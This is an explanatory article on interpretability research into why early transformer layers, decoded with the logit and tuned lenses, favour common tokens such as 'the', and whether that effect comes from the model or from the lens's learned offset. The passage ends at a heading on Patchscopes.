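# Frequency priors in early transformer layers and their influence on final outputs

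## How a transformer builds a prediction, and what a frequency prior is

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Most current models are transformers, neural networks that process the text through a stack of layers. A frequency prior is a model's tendency to favour what was common in its training text, before using the evidence in the prompt or despite it. Interest in frequency priors comes largely from experiments that convert a transformer's internal state after its first few layers into a prediction of the next word. The top candidate is very often a common item such as "the", even where the prompt calls for something else. By the last layer, the prediction usually fits the prompt.

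### From tokens to logits

The model first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers studied in much of the early work, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Model families differ in how they split text. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Colosseum", which Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits into four tokens.

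An embedding table turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (1,600 of them in the largest GPT-2). The vector then passes through the model's layers, often called "blocks". The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) puts the number of layers at 12 to 96 or more. Each token position has its own vector and produces its own prediction of the next token.

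A layer has two parts. One is attention, the only part that moves information between positions. In simplified form its output at position i is a weighted sum over that position and the earlier ones:

a_i = Σ α_ij x_j, summed over all j ≤ i

Here x_j is the vector at position j, and the weight α_ij is larger when positions i and j match better by a measure the model learned in training. Real models transform the vectors before summing them and run several of these operations, called "heads", in parallel. At the last word of "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", attention can bring in information from "chicken" and "road", but not from any later words.

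The other part is a feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on one position at a time:

MLP(h) = W_2 σ(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2

The matrix W_1 expands the vector into a larger set of hidden units, called neurons. σ is a simple nonlinear function, and W_2 brings the result back to the original size. Each neuron has its own output vector, a column of W_2, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activity. A single neuron can therefore raise or lower the scores of particular tokens.

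Both parts add their results to a running vector and leave what was already there in place. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the state after layer ℓ as a sum:

h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ

The starting term h_0 is the token's embedding. After layer 2, the stream holds the embedding and four additions. This early state has the same number of entries as the final one, so researchers can treat it as if it were final, although the architecture doesn't guarantee that the result will be meaningful.

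After the last layer the model normalises the vector. In the common version, layer normalisation, it subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned rescaling. The division matters for some of the frequency mechanisms at the output stage. A component that adds a very large vector shrinks the relative contribution of every other component, and so can flatten the whole prediction without favouring any one token. A final matrix, the unembedding W_U, then turns the normalised vector into one score per vocabulary token. These scores are logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

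p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j), summed over all tokens j

Adding the same constant to every logit changes nothing, since only the differences count. The token with the highest logit is the top-1 prediction.

### Predicting without context

The unigram distribution of a corpus is each token's share of the corpus, regardless of context. A toy corpus shows why a predictor might fall back on it. If the training text is the phrase "the cat the sat" repeated without end, the unigram distribution is 0.5 for "the" and 0.25 each for "cat" and "sat".

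Training penalises a language model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A predictor with no access to the context has to give the same probabilities q at every position. If p is the unigram distribution, its average loss is

−Σ p_i log q_i = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

The first term, H(p) = −Σ p_i log p_i, is the entropy of p. It measures how uncertain the next token is to someone who knows only the frequencies, and it does not depend on the predictor. The second term, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i), is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the best a predictor can do without context is output the corpus frequencies. Measured in bits (base-2 logarithms), three candidate predictors compare as follows.

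| Probabilities for "the", "cat", "sat" | Average loss (bits) | Excess over entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 (corpus frequencies) | 1.500 | 0 |
| one third each | 1.585 | 0.085 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.822 | 0.322 |

In this text, the word after "cat" or "sat" is always "the", and the word after "the" is equally likely to be "cat" or "sat". A predictor that uses only the previous word therefore has an average loss of 0.5 bits. With two words of context, the loss falls to zero. A predictor whose frequency prior overrode this evidence would still use the unigram distribution right after "the" and put half its probability on a second "the", which never occurs in the text.

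The predictor in the table's last row ranks "the" first, as the corpus frequencies do, yet it has the worst loss of the three. Many distributions rank a common token first, so finding one at the top of a model's prediction in an experiment does not by itself establish that the model has reproduced the unigram distribution.

Softmax exponentiates the logits, so a model outputs the unigram distribution exactly when each token's logit equals the log of its corpus frequency plus a constant shared by all tokens. In the toy corpus, "the" is twice as frequent as each of the other two tokens, so its logit must be about 0.69 (the natural log of 2) higher than theirs. Researchers looking for a frequency prior inside a model therefore often look for something that orders tokens by log frequency.

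Real models pass through a stage like this during training. Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues (2022), in *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models*, note that after only a few hundred training updates, a typical model has learned little grammar or meaning but already outputs the unigram distribution of its training corpus. This finding about the final output of a barely trained model does not entail the observation about "the", which concerns early layers of a fully trained model.

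*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) argues that the best strategy for early layers is to fall back on corpus statistics, because they have little else to use. A state in these layers has passed through few attention layers, so it holds little information about the rest of the prompt. It also has not reached the middle feed-forward blocks, where earlier studies located much of a model's factual knowledge. The paper illustrates the strategy with the best single guess, which would be a very common token, since the ten most frequent tokens make up roughly a quarter of English Wikipedia. It also argues that the pressures of training produce this strategy naturally.

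The argument is plausible but incomplete. Ordinary training scores only the prediction after the last layer, so layer 1 is not penalised for a state that would decode badly if the model stopped there. Corpus frequencies are optimal for a predictor that is scored, but this does not automatically apply to an early layer. Whether early layers do predict corpus frequencies has to be measured.

### Decoding the intermediate layers

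The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, introduced the simplest instrument for the job, the logit lens. It applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding to the state h at an intermediate layer:

LogitLens(h) = W_U Norm(h)

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) shows that the model's real output is W_U Norm(h + everything the later layers add), and that the logit lens sets those additions to zero.

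The lens gives readable results for GPT-2, but it would return noise for a model that rotated its vectors arbitrarily at each layer and undid the rotations later, even if both models computed exactly the same output. nostalgebraist suggested two reasons why GPT-2 does not do this. Each layer adds to the stream, which makes it easy to keep the same coordinates throughout, and a common training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones.

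When applied to the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, the lens showed a rough progression with depth. The early layers sometimes looked like nonsense and sometimes like "very simple guesses about the output". Later layers gave words of the right type, then better candidates. For instance, after "model with 175", one intermediate layer's top prediction was "million", where the real text has "billion". The post considers whether very early states might be naive guesses made without context, and reports that they often look that way but just as often decode to something odd, such as "Garland". It does not single out common tokens as the typical early prediction.

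The logit lens works poorly on some models, and Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to replace it. They insert a learned affine map, that is, a matrix A and an offset b, with a separate pair for each layer:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A h + b)

Training adjusts only A and b, and the language model stays frozen. The training objective is to minimise the average of KL(p_final ‖ p_lens) over a large sample of text, where p_final is the model's output distribution and p_lens is the distribution the lens gives at that layer. At the start of training, A leaves the vector unchanged. Because the lens is trained to match the model's output rather than the true next token, training doesn't reward it for learning facts about language that the model lacks.

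Neither lens can show what the model does with a state. Barez and colleagues call both methods correlational. The decoded tokens represent at most information that someone could recover from the state, and the later layers may never use it. A lens that involves training can also score well by predicting common tokens such as commas and spaces, a problem that the forum post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports in a newer method.

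### Changing the intermediate layers

Researchers can find out what information a model uses by changing something inside it and observing the output. Activation patching is a targeted way to do this. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the first prompt and saves its internal activations, then runs the second while overwriting one activation with its saved value from the first. If the logit of "Paris" rises and that of "Rome" falls, that activation carries information about the landmark that the rest of the model uses. Repeating this for each layer and position shows where that information affects the output.

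The direction of copying affects the conclusion. Suppose one prompt elicits the behaviour of interest and a corrupted version does not. Copying an activation from the good run into the corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. If the model needs two components together, restoring only one does not restore the behaviour, although damaging either one breaks it. Damaging one component does not break the behaviour if either is enough on its own.

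In ablation, the experimenter removes a component or a direction, or fixes it at its average, and again observes the output. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy et al., 2023) reports the objection that both zeros and averages can put the model in states it would never reach by itself. The alternative is to insert the value from another input. A small effect is also hard to interpret, because other components sometimes compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backup components compensated for about 70 per cent of what the experimenters had removed.

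Patching can also miss a frequency prior, because it detects only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" will miss any component that behaves identically in both. It would therefore miss a preference for common tokens that was the same in every prompt. Fixing that preference at its average would not reveal it either, since the average of a constant is the constant. An experimenter would have to set it to zero, reverse it or vary its strength, which risks putting the model in an unnatural state.

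A single intervention therefore proves little. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls for a pattern of results in which patching restores a behaviour, ablation destroys it, and the effect holds on new prompts.

### What is frequent, and what follows from it

"Frequent" can refer to different counts. Token frequency is the share of a corpus that a token makes up, and "the" ranks first by this measure. Digit frequency compares digits with one another, for example how often numbers in the corpus begin with 1 versus 7. A digit can be the most common of the ten and still be a much rarer token than "the". Entity or fact frequency is how often a name, or a pairing such as a landmark and its city, occurs in the training text. Token counts are a poor guide to this because the pieces of "Colosseum" can appear in unrelated words, and "New" is common for reasons unrelated to the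 Statue of Liberty's location. A model could have a strong prior over tokens and none over facts, or the reverse.

The observation about early layers directly supports the claim that early states decode to frequent tokens. A lens and a token count are enough to test this claim, provided the result is not an artifact of the lens. Other conclusions people are tempted to draw from the observation need more evidence.

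Saying that the model uses a frequency default is a different claim. It means that some part of the model shifts predictions towards common tokens, and that this shift affects what the model later computes or outputs. Testing this requires an intervention. If an experimenter removes whatever makes an early state decode to "the" and the final output stays the same, the decoded "the" played no part in producing that output. A frequency default also need not come from the early layers. A bias or a group of neurons next to the unembedding could supply one even if the model's early states decoded to nonsense.

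The most practically important claim is that such a default causes errors in the output. Supporting it would require evidence that wrong answers are biased towards whatever was frequent in training, and that weakening the default makes the model give the right answer more often. Showing that models make more mistakes about rare facts than about common ones is not enough, because a model has had fewer chances to learn rare facts. A default could also operate in every forward pass without doing harm, if context reliably overrides it by the last layer.

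## The measurement: common tokens dominate early-layer predictions

In a paper released in October 2025 and revised in March 2026, Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to decode every layer of four language models and counted how often the top-1 prediction was a very common token. Very common tokens made up most of the top-1 predictions in the first layers but only a minority by the output.

### How the experiment worked

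The four models were OpenAI's GPT2-XL (2019), Pythia-6.9B from the research group EleutherAI (2023), and Meta's Llama2-7B (2023) and Llama3-8B (2024). All are base models, trained only to continue text, not to act as chat assistants. They have about 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

The researchers made the prompts, or "prefixes", by cutting English Wikipedia paragraphs at random points between words and keeping the text before each cut. The shortest prefixes are fragments such as "Volume production". One of roughly median length has about thirty words on a university baseball team and ends with "a member of the Metro Atlantic". For each prefix, the model predicted one next token, and the researchers recorded the tuned lens's top-1 prediction after every layer. They used the lenses that Belrose and colleagues had trained and released for these models.

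Because every cut falls between words, the sample leaves out positions where a model only has to finish a word, such as the last pieces of "Colosseum". Those predictions are often easy, so results for running text could differ somewhat.

To define "common", the researchers split English Wikipedia into each model's own tokens, ranked the tokens by count and sorted them into four buckets. The ten most frequent tokens make up 23 to 25 per cent of the corpus, depending on the model. The next 90 make up 16 to 20 per cent, and the next 900 make up 16 to 21 per cent. The last bucket holds the remaining tens of thousands of tokens, which make up 35 to 40 per cent. The counts come from Wikipedia rather than each model's training text, but this probably matters little with buckets this coarse, since words like "the" and "of" rank near the top in almost any large body of English.

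### The results

At layer 1 of Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75 per cent of the top-1 predictions, compared with about 33 per cent at the model's output. Tokens outside the thousand most frequent ranked first for about 10 per cent of prefixes in early layers, and for roughly four times as many at the output. The other three models showed a similar trend. The logit lens does not show this trend in the same models, so the finding depends on the tuned lens being reliable.

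Gupta and colleagues then measured how often early predictions change. Their flip rate is the share of a layer's top-1 predictions that differ from the model's final ones. If a layer ranks "the" first for 100 prefixes and the model finally predicts something else for 80 of them, the flip rate for those predictions is 80 per cent.

At layer 1 of Pythia-6.9B, almost 80 per cent of the predictions in the top bucket flipped, and Llama3-8B had a similar rate. Nearly all predictions of tokens outside the hundred most frequent flipped. The paper's introduction puts the flip rate for all early predictions at more than 80 per cent, but a later passage puts it at about 60 to 80 per cent. Flip rates fell with depth, necessarily reaching zero at the last layer, whose predictions are the final outputs.

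The near-total failure of the rarer predictions is odd, because a lens trained to match the model's output should rank an uncommon token first only when the evidence for it is strong. Such evidence is sometimes available early. In the 12-layer model studied in *Darkness Visible* (2026), "Lincoln" is the top prediction after "Abraham" from the first layer on. If Pythia's rare early predictions were like this, many would survive. Noise in the lens may explain why they don't. According to *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026), a 2025 revision of the tuned-lens paper describes the released lenses as severely undertrained.

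### Comparison with a predictor that ignores the input

The ten most common tokens make up 75 per cent of top-ranked predictions at layer 1 and about 24 per cent of token occurrences in Wikipedia. Picking only the top-ranked token favours common tokens even when the underlying probabilities are accurate, so this difference does not show that layer 1 overrates common tokens threefold.

Common tokens can make up a much larger share of a predictor's top-1 predictions than of its probability. A predictor that outputs the unigram distribution for every prefix gives the ten most frequent tokens, the top bucket, their corpus share of about 24 per cent. But its top-1 prediction is always the most frequent token, so 100 per cent of its top-1 predictions fall in the top bucket. The same effect probably helps to explain why the top bucket's share at the output, 33 per cent, is above its corpus share.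 When a prompt leaves many continuations open, the most likely token is often a common one, even if it is probably wrong.

A predictor that ignored its input would choose a token from the top bucket 100 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for layer 1 and 33 per cent for the full model. Layer 1 put a less common token first for up to a quarter of the prefixes, which suggests that it already carries some information about the prefix. The predictions inside the top bucket also varied. In Pythia-6.9B, "the" was the most frequent prediction at the output but only the second most frequent in early layers, whereas a constant predictor would produce only one token.

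Flip rates are a stricter test of whether layer 1 uses its input, because a predictor could vary its output at random without doing so. If just over 75 per cent of layer 1's predictions are in the top bucket and just over 20 per cent of those remain the final prediction, then layer 1 already has the model's final prediction for at least 15 per cent of all prefixes. Any predictor that ignores the prefix can't match the final prediction more often than the most common final prediction occurs. In Pythia-6.9B that prediction is "the", which makes up 4 to 5 per cent of the corpus. The paper does not report how often "the" is the final prediction, but if it is overrepresented there as much as the top bucket is (33 against 24 per cent), its share would be about 6 per cent.

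| Predictor | Top-1 predictions among the ten most frequent tokens | Top-1 predictions that match the model's final one |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram distribution for every prefix | 100% | about 6% (estimate) |
| Layer 1 of Pythia-6.9B | over 75% | at least 15% (derived) |
| Output of Pythia-6.9B | about 33% | 100% |

Chance could explain the 15 per cent only if the estimate were far too low and "the" were the final prediction more than three times as often as it occurs in Wikipedia.

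Accuracy figures from another model support the same conclusion. In *Darkness Visible*, the tuned lens's top-1 prediction was correct for 3.5 per cent of tokens at the embedding, before any layer had run, 9.0 per cent after the first layer, and 29.7 per cent after the ninth. On Wikipedia, always answering "the" would be correct 4 to 5 per cent of the time. The test text may have differed from Wikipedia, so the comparison is loose, but the prediction after the first layer seems to be correct about twice as often as always answering "the".

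The most likely source of this early information is the current token, which the residual stream holds from the start. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) reports that a tuned lens can approximate bigram statistics (how often each token follows the current one) even from the embedding alone. The correlation with the bigram model's surprisal, the negative log of the probability it gives to a token, was above 0.90. A predictor with one token of context would still rank common tokens first much of the time, because "the" and the comma follow many words. One would expect roughly a large but incomplete majority for the top bucket from such a predictor.

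### The "guess-then-refine" hypothesis

Gupta and colleagues explain their results with a "guess-then-refine" hypothesis, in which the common tokens in early layers are statistical guesses, made because those layers lack context, and later layers replace most of them with tokens that fit the prompt. The general idea goes back to *interpreting GPT*, where nostalgebraist compared GPT-2's progress through its layers to repeatedly refining a guess. The newer paper measures how often the guess changes and how common the guessed tokens are, which the post did not.

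The hypothesis describes well what the tuned lens decodes at each depth in all four models. It is less certain that the hypothesis explains how the models work, because any system whose information improves with depth would produce the same numbers.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an early state reveals only that the last word of the prompt is "in". Across all prompts that end this way, the model's final prediction is "the" 25 per cent of the time, and otherwise one of hundreds of places, years and other words, none of them above 3 per cent. The best single prediction from "in" alone is then "the", and it will flip in 75 per cent of cases. Common early predictions and a high flip rate both follow from the missing context. The later layers may add information about the rest of the prompt, after which the lens decodes something else, without any layer having to read the early "the" and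 correct it.

The flip rate may also make the change look more abrupt than it is, because it tracks only the top-ranked token. It counts a flip whether the final token ranked second or 20,000th at layer 1. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) counted how often the model's final token was in a tuned lens's top five. At layer 1, it was there about twice as often as it was in first place. They conclude that early layers set up several candidates at once and that most of the remaining depth is used to choose among them. If so, many flips promote a token that was already a strong candidate, and it is misleading to describe them as "replacing a guess".

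Without using a lens, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found evidence in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that layers do undo earlier work. They measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, each layer tended to add a vector partly opposed to the one before, with an average similarity of about −0.2. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. They describe this as "propose-and-reject", in which a layer writes candidate features and the next layer removes some of them.

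This probably isn't the mechanism behind the flips, although it resembles guess-then-refine. GPT-2 was one of the two families without the reversals, yet GPT2-XL shows the same early dominance of common tokens as the other models in the bucket experiment. Patrawala and colleagues also did not test whether the content that layers remove is related to token frequency.

Gupta and colleagues' bucket and flip-rate results support the claim that early states decode to frequent tokens, but they do not show whether the model uses a frequency default. Only an intervention could show whether the early guess affects the output, but the paper's patching experiments examine how models choose an answer in multiple-choice and similar tasks.

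### Other and newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repetition of the bucket experiment on newer models. In the closest study, Lombardo and colleagues trained their own tuned lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Both families came out in late 2024, a few months after Llama3-8B. The text used for the measurements included web pages, scientific papers and code as well as Wikipedia.

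At layer 1, the lens's top prediction already matched the model's final one in about 20 per cent of cases according to one passage of the paper, and in 28 to 33 per cent according to another. These figures imply flip rates of roughly 67 to 80 per cent, close to those of the older models. Some of the difference from Pythia may come from the text, since code is often repetitive and the sample was not restricted to the starts of words. The study supports the claim that most early predictions change in these models too, but it cannot show that the early ones are common words, because the researchers did not sort predictions by token frequency.

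*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) used the logit lens to measure the depth at which five models, including Pythia-70m and Pythia-1.4b, settle on their final predictions. Predictions of high-frequency tokens settled at 61 to 72 per cent of the model's depth, and those of low-frequency tokens at 78 to 90 per cent. The order was the same with the tuned lens. This pattern would be expected if early layers rank common tokens first and later layers have to move rare ones above them, although rare tokens may also need more context to predict.

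Under the logit lens, the gap grew with model size, from about 6 per cent of total depth in Pythia-70m to about 29 per cent in Pythia-1.4b. Both models are smaller than any in the bucket experiment, and it is unknown whether the trend continues in much larger models.

The evidence for a more recent commercial model is only indirect. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applied a new lens to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found the output noisy and largely uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. This is consistent with the bucket experiment, because the lens estimates which tokens a state makes the model more likely to produce at any later point in the text, averaged over many contexts. It isn't fitted to the model's next-token distribution, so Claude could have an early preference for common next tokens that the lens doesn't show.

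## Does the frequency come from the model or from the lens?

Common tokens dominate early-layer predictions under the tuned lens but not under the logit lens. When Gupta and colleagues applied the logit lens, most of the early top-1 predictions were tokens outside the thousand most frequent.

They attribute this to the logit lens failing to decode early states. If the top token is close to arbitrary, it will usually be a rare one, because the bucket of rare tokens has tens of thousands of entries and the bucket of the most common tokens has ten. This explanation is plausible, and it makes the logit lens result poor evidence that the model prefers rare tokens early on. But the common tokens in the tuned lens result could still come from the lens itself, because it passes every state through a trained map.

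### The bias of the logit lens

Belrose and colleagues had already measured how much the logit lens distorts predictions. They averaged each token's probability over a large sample of text, once using the lens at a given layer and once using the model's final output, and computed the KL divergence between the two averaged distributions. They call a lens unbiased if the averages match for every token, which makes the divergence zero.

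In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens had a bias of around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia-160M and the far larger Pythia-12B differ by only 0.0068 bits. GPT-Neo is one of the models on which the logit lens works badly, so the bias may be smaller in other models. The lens has a different problem in BLOOM and OPT-125M, where its top prediction is often just the input token in more than half of the layers.

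One likely cause is that the later layers' additions, which the logit lens leaves out, need not average to zero. A model could rely on those layers to add roughly the same vector at every position. The simplest repair is to give the lens a learned offset b for each layer:

DebiasedLens(h) = LogitLens(h + b)

The tuned lens has both this offset and the matrix A, and its bias is much lower. The offset is the same for every prompt, so it can make common tokens rank highest whatever the state contains.

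### What a lens outputs when the state is uninformative

Suppose an early state carried no information at all about the next token. The lens could then do no better than return one fixed distribution c for every prompt. Training would choose c to minimise the average of KL(p ‖ c), where p is the model's final distribution for a prompt. If p̄ is the mean of these final distributions, the average splits into two terms:

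E[KL(p ‖ c)] = E[KL(p ‖ p̄)] + KL(p̄ ‖ c)

Only the last term depends on c, and it is zero when c equals p̄, so the best constant output is p̄, the mean of the model's final distributions. A well-trained model's predictions, averaged over a lot of text, come close to each token's frequency. So a lens that got no information from the state would output roughly the unigram distribution, and its top-1 prediction would be the same very common token for every prompt.

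That token need not be one the model ever picks. Take a vocabulary of three tokens and two equally common contexts.

| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final distribution in context 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | B |
| Final distribution in context 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | C |
| Mean, the best constant output | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | A |

The model always ranks B or C first, yet the lens ranks A first in both contexts. The lens's average divergence from the model is 0.6 bits. A constant output of (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) would rank B and C above A, but it would raise the divergence to about 0.75 bits, so training pushes the lens towards ranking A first. The flip rate in this example is 100 per cent, although no layer has made or revised a prediction.

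By the same reasoning, when a state carries some information, the ideal lens output is the average of the model's final distributions over all prompts whose states the lens cannot distinguish. As the state becomes more informative, that group of prompts gets smaller and the average becomes less like the unigram distribution.

At layer 1 of Pythia-6.9B, the tuned lens matches the model's final prediction more often than any constant output plausibly could, so early states do contain some information about that prediction. The common tokens in the lens's early outputs still have two possible explanations. Early layers may write a preference for common tokens into the residual stream, where later layers could use it. Or the early state may hold only a little decodable information about the next token, and the lens fills in the average for the rest. The bucket results would look much the same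 in either case.

### The controls on the tuned lens

Gupta and colleagues give three reasons to believe that their result reflects the states and not the lens.

They compared each token's average probability at four intermediate layers of Pythia-6.9B with its average at the model's output. The averages matched under the tuned lens, whereas the logit lens gave common tokens far too little probability. The tuned lens therefore doesn't inflate common tokens on average. But a lens that returned the average output distribution, p̄, for every prompt would also pass this test.

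Training pushes any lens with an offset towards passing this test. If the offset could adjust each token's logit separately, the derivative of the loss with respect to token i's offset would be the average of q_i − p_i, where q is the lens's distribution, so training would settle only where the averages of q_i and p_i are equal. The tuned lens's offset has far fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens, so the match should be only approximate. The match is a sign that training worked, but it isn't evidence about what the early states contain.

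Frequent events tend to dominate a KL loss, so the lens might have learned a good map only for common tokens. The researchers reply that each layer's map was trained separately with the same loss, so this fault should show up at every layer, whereas the common tokens become less frequent with depth. That is a fair answer to the worry about the loss, but it doesn't help to choose between the two accounts, because a lens that fills in the average would also do so less as the states became more informative.

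In the most direct control, Gupta and colleagues retrained the lens for Pythia-6.9B after reducing the contribution of "the" to the loss by a factor of 1,000. They wanted the lens to receive updates for "the" about as often as for a token ranked between 101 and 1,000 by frequency. "The" was still the second most frequent top-1 prediction in early layers, far ahead of the tokens in that range. They conclude that the early states do contain "the".

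How much this proves depends on what the masking did, and their description fits more than one procedure. If they multiplied the "the" term of the KL sum by 1/1,000 in every prompt, the ideal lens would shrink the probability of "the" about a thousandfold relative to other tokens, even in prompts where the model gives it a probability of 90 per cent. A fully trained lens would then hardly ever rank "the" first, whatever the states contained. If "the" still ranked first, that would suggest that training was incomplete or that "the" rose together with other common tokens. The second explanation is quite possible, because the lens computes all its logits from a single vector and the researchers reduced the weight of only one common token. If the output head stores frequency along a shared direction, an offset that raises "of", "and" and the comma will raise "the" too.

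Alternatively, they may have dropped nearly all the training positions where the next token is "the". That would barely change the average, because the model also gives "the" some probability at positions where another word follows. If its probability averages 4.5 per cent overall and 40 per cent where "the" does come next, for example, the average without those positions is still about 2.8 per cent, enough to keep "the" among the most common tokens. In that case, a lens that fills in the average would give the same result they observed.

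Together, the three controls make it unlikely that the lens is crudely faulty, but none of them distinguishes a frequency guess in the model's state from an average supplied by the lens.

### Removing the offset

The best evidence on this point comes from an appendix of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which compares lenses layer by layer. In the early layers (0 to 33), the directions that the logit lens and the tuned lens assign to each token have a cosine similarity of around 0.9, so the matrix A changes little. Yet the two lenses almost never agree on the top token. When the researchers removed the offset b, the divergence between the lenses' outputs fell to nearly zero. They conclude that the tuned lens's advantage in these layers comes from the offset alone, and that the lens is "ignoring the input".

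A lens that fills in the average would behave like this. The appendix does not list which tokens the offset favours, but the derivation above gives a strong reason to expect common ones.

The result may not fully apply to the older models in the bucket experiment, where the lens seems to combine an average with some information about the current token. Nobody appears to have published the bucket counts for Pythia or Llama with the offset removed, although computing them with the released lenses would take little work.

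The same appendix shows that the tuned lens outputs averages in later layers, where the states hold more information. On a prompt where the model must work out "Mars" before answering "red", the tuned lens ranks "red" first from layer 38 onward and mostly misses "Mars". On a poetry prompt, it outputs whitespace. The researchers suggest that the lens detects what kind of token will come next and outputs the most likely token of that kind, which amounts to averaging over a narrower group of prompts.

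### Does the tuned lens read what the model uses?

Belrose and colleagues ran causal tests of whether the lens and the model rely on the same directions in the residual stream. They searched for the directions whose removal changes the lens's output most, then removed each one from the running model and measured how far the final output moved. At layer 18 of 24 in Pythia-410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. In Pythia-160M, they replaced the ten most influential directions with values from another input and compared how the lens's output and the model's output shifted. The shifts agreed better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens, and better in later layers than in early ones.

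So the tuned lens picks up features that the model uses, at least late in the network. But the correlation test cannot detect a constant preference for common tokens, because the researchers removed each direction by fixing it at its average. The lens's offset is outside the model, so removing directions from the model's state cannot test it.

Another check in their paper indicates how much a lens can contribute by itself. They decoded directions from the weight matrices of a small Pythia model into lists of tokens, and scored each list by how similar its tokens were. For one set of attention directions, the tuned lens scored 0.124 on the real weights and 0.116 on randomly shuffled ones, while the logit lens scored 0.075 and 0.070. Most of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens therefore does not come from the model's weights.

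There is also evidence that trained lenses recover real content. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), a learned linear lens raised decoding accuracy in the middle layers from 5–8 per cent to 30–36 per cent, a gain that a lens with a constant output could not produce. Gupta and colleagues patched states from a sentiment task into runs on multiple-choice questions. In three of their four models, all except Llama3-8B, the tuned lens correctly predicted the layer from which the patched state began to determine the answer. Both results concern how models work towards an answer in the middle of the network, so they lend little support to what the lens shows at layer 1.

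An early state can also hold information that neither lens can decode. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) used function vectors, which are extracted from a model's activations on examples of a task and added to the residual stream to make the model perform it. Adding them worked best at layers 2 to 8. With a vector for naming capital cities, a Llama base model gave the right answer 88 per cent of the time, but the logit lens and a simplified tuned lens each decoded that answer in only 5.6 per cent of cases. The simplified tuned lens closed only one of the 14 such gaps between steering and logit-lens accuracy.

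A lens outputs the average prediction wherever its map cannot extract anything better, but the state may still contain a lot of information that later layers can use. Gupta and colleagues attribute early predictions of common tokens such as "the" to the model's lack of context, but part of the explanation could be that an affine map is too simple to decode the context that is already there.

### Decoding methods without a trained offset

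A lens with no offset of its own would avoid part of the problem. One is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026 and applied to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It replaces the later layers with a matrix J that records how a small change in the state at one layer changes the final state, averaged over many texts and positions:

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U Norm(J h))

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) was motivated by the criticism that the tuned lens's training rewards anything that predicts the final output, whether or not the model computes with it. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) contains a small example of the difference between information that predicts the output and information the model uses. The researchers used each lens to choose the layer at which to steer Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. With the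 logit lens, they chose the best layer or came close in four of five families of tasks. With the tuned lens, they did so in only one, although it decodes the middle layers better.

The J-lens doesn't settle whether the frequency comes from the model or from the lens, because its output is mostly noise in the early layers. Its matrix is an average of Jacobians from very different contexts, and *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that such an average need not behave like any of them.

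Several researchers have tried to improve the J-lens. The post *R-Lens making J-Lens more faithful on early layers* changes how the method passes gradients back through the network to reduce the build-up of errors, and reports clearer early output. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, found no improvement from the R-lens in early layers. The J++-lens, which Petrowitsch and colleagues use to detect hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, sorts states into eight clusters, computes a Jacobian for each and combines the Jacobians with fitted weights. The fitting favours weights that make the lens show the intermediate step of a reasoning task, such as an organ that the prompt describes but does not name. The lens therefore favours meaningful words by design, so the absence of "the" from its output would not be informative.

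Leaving out the trained offset doesn't remove all frequency information from a lens either, because every lens here reuses the model's output head. In GPT-2 small, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* found that a bias term shared by the logit lens and the J-lens had a correlation of 0.656 with log token frequency. Removing this term from the logit lens at layer 0 worsened the median rank of the model's own next token from 43 to 910.

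### Patchscopes: decoding with the model itself

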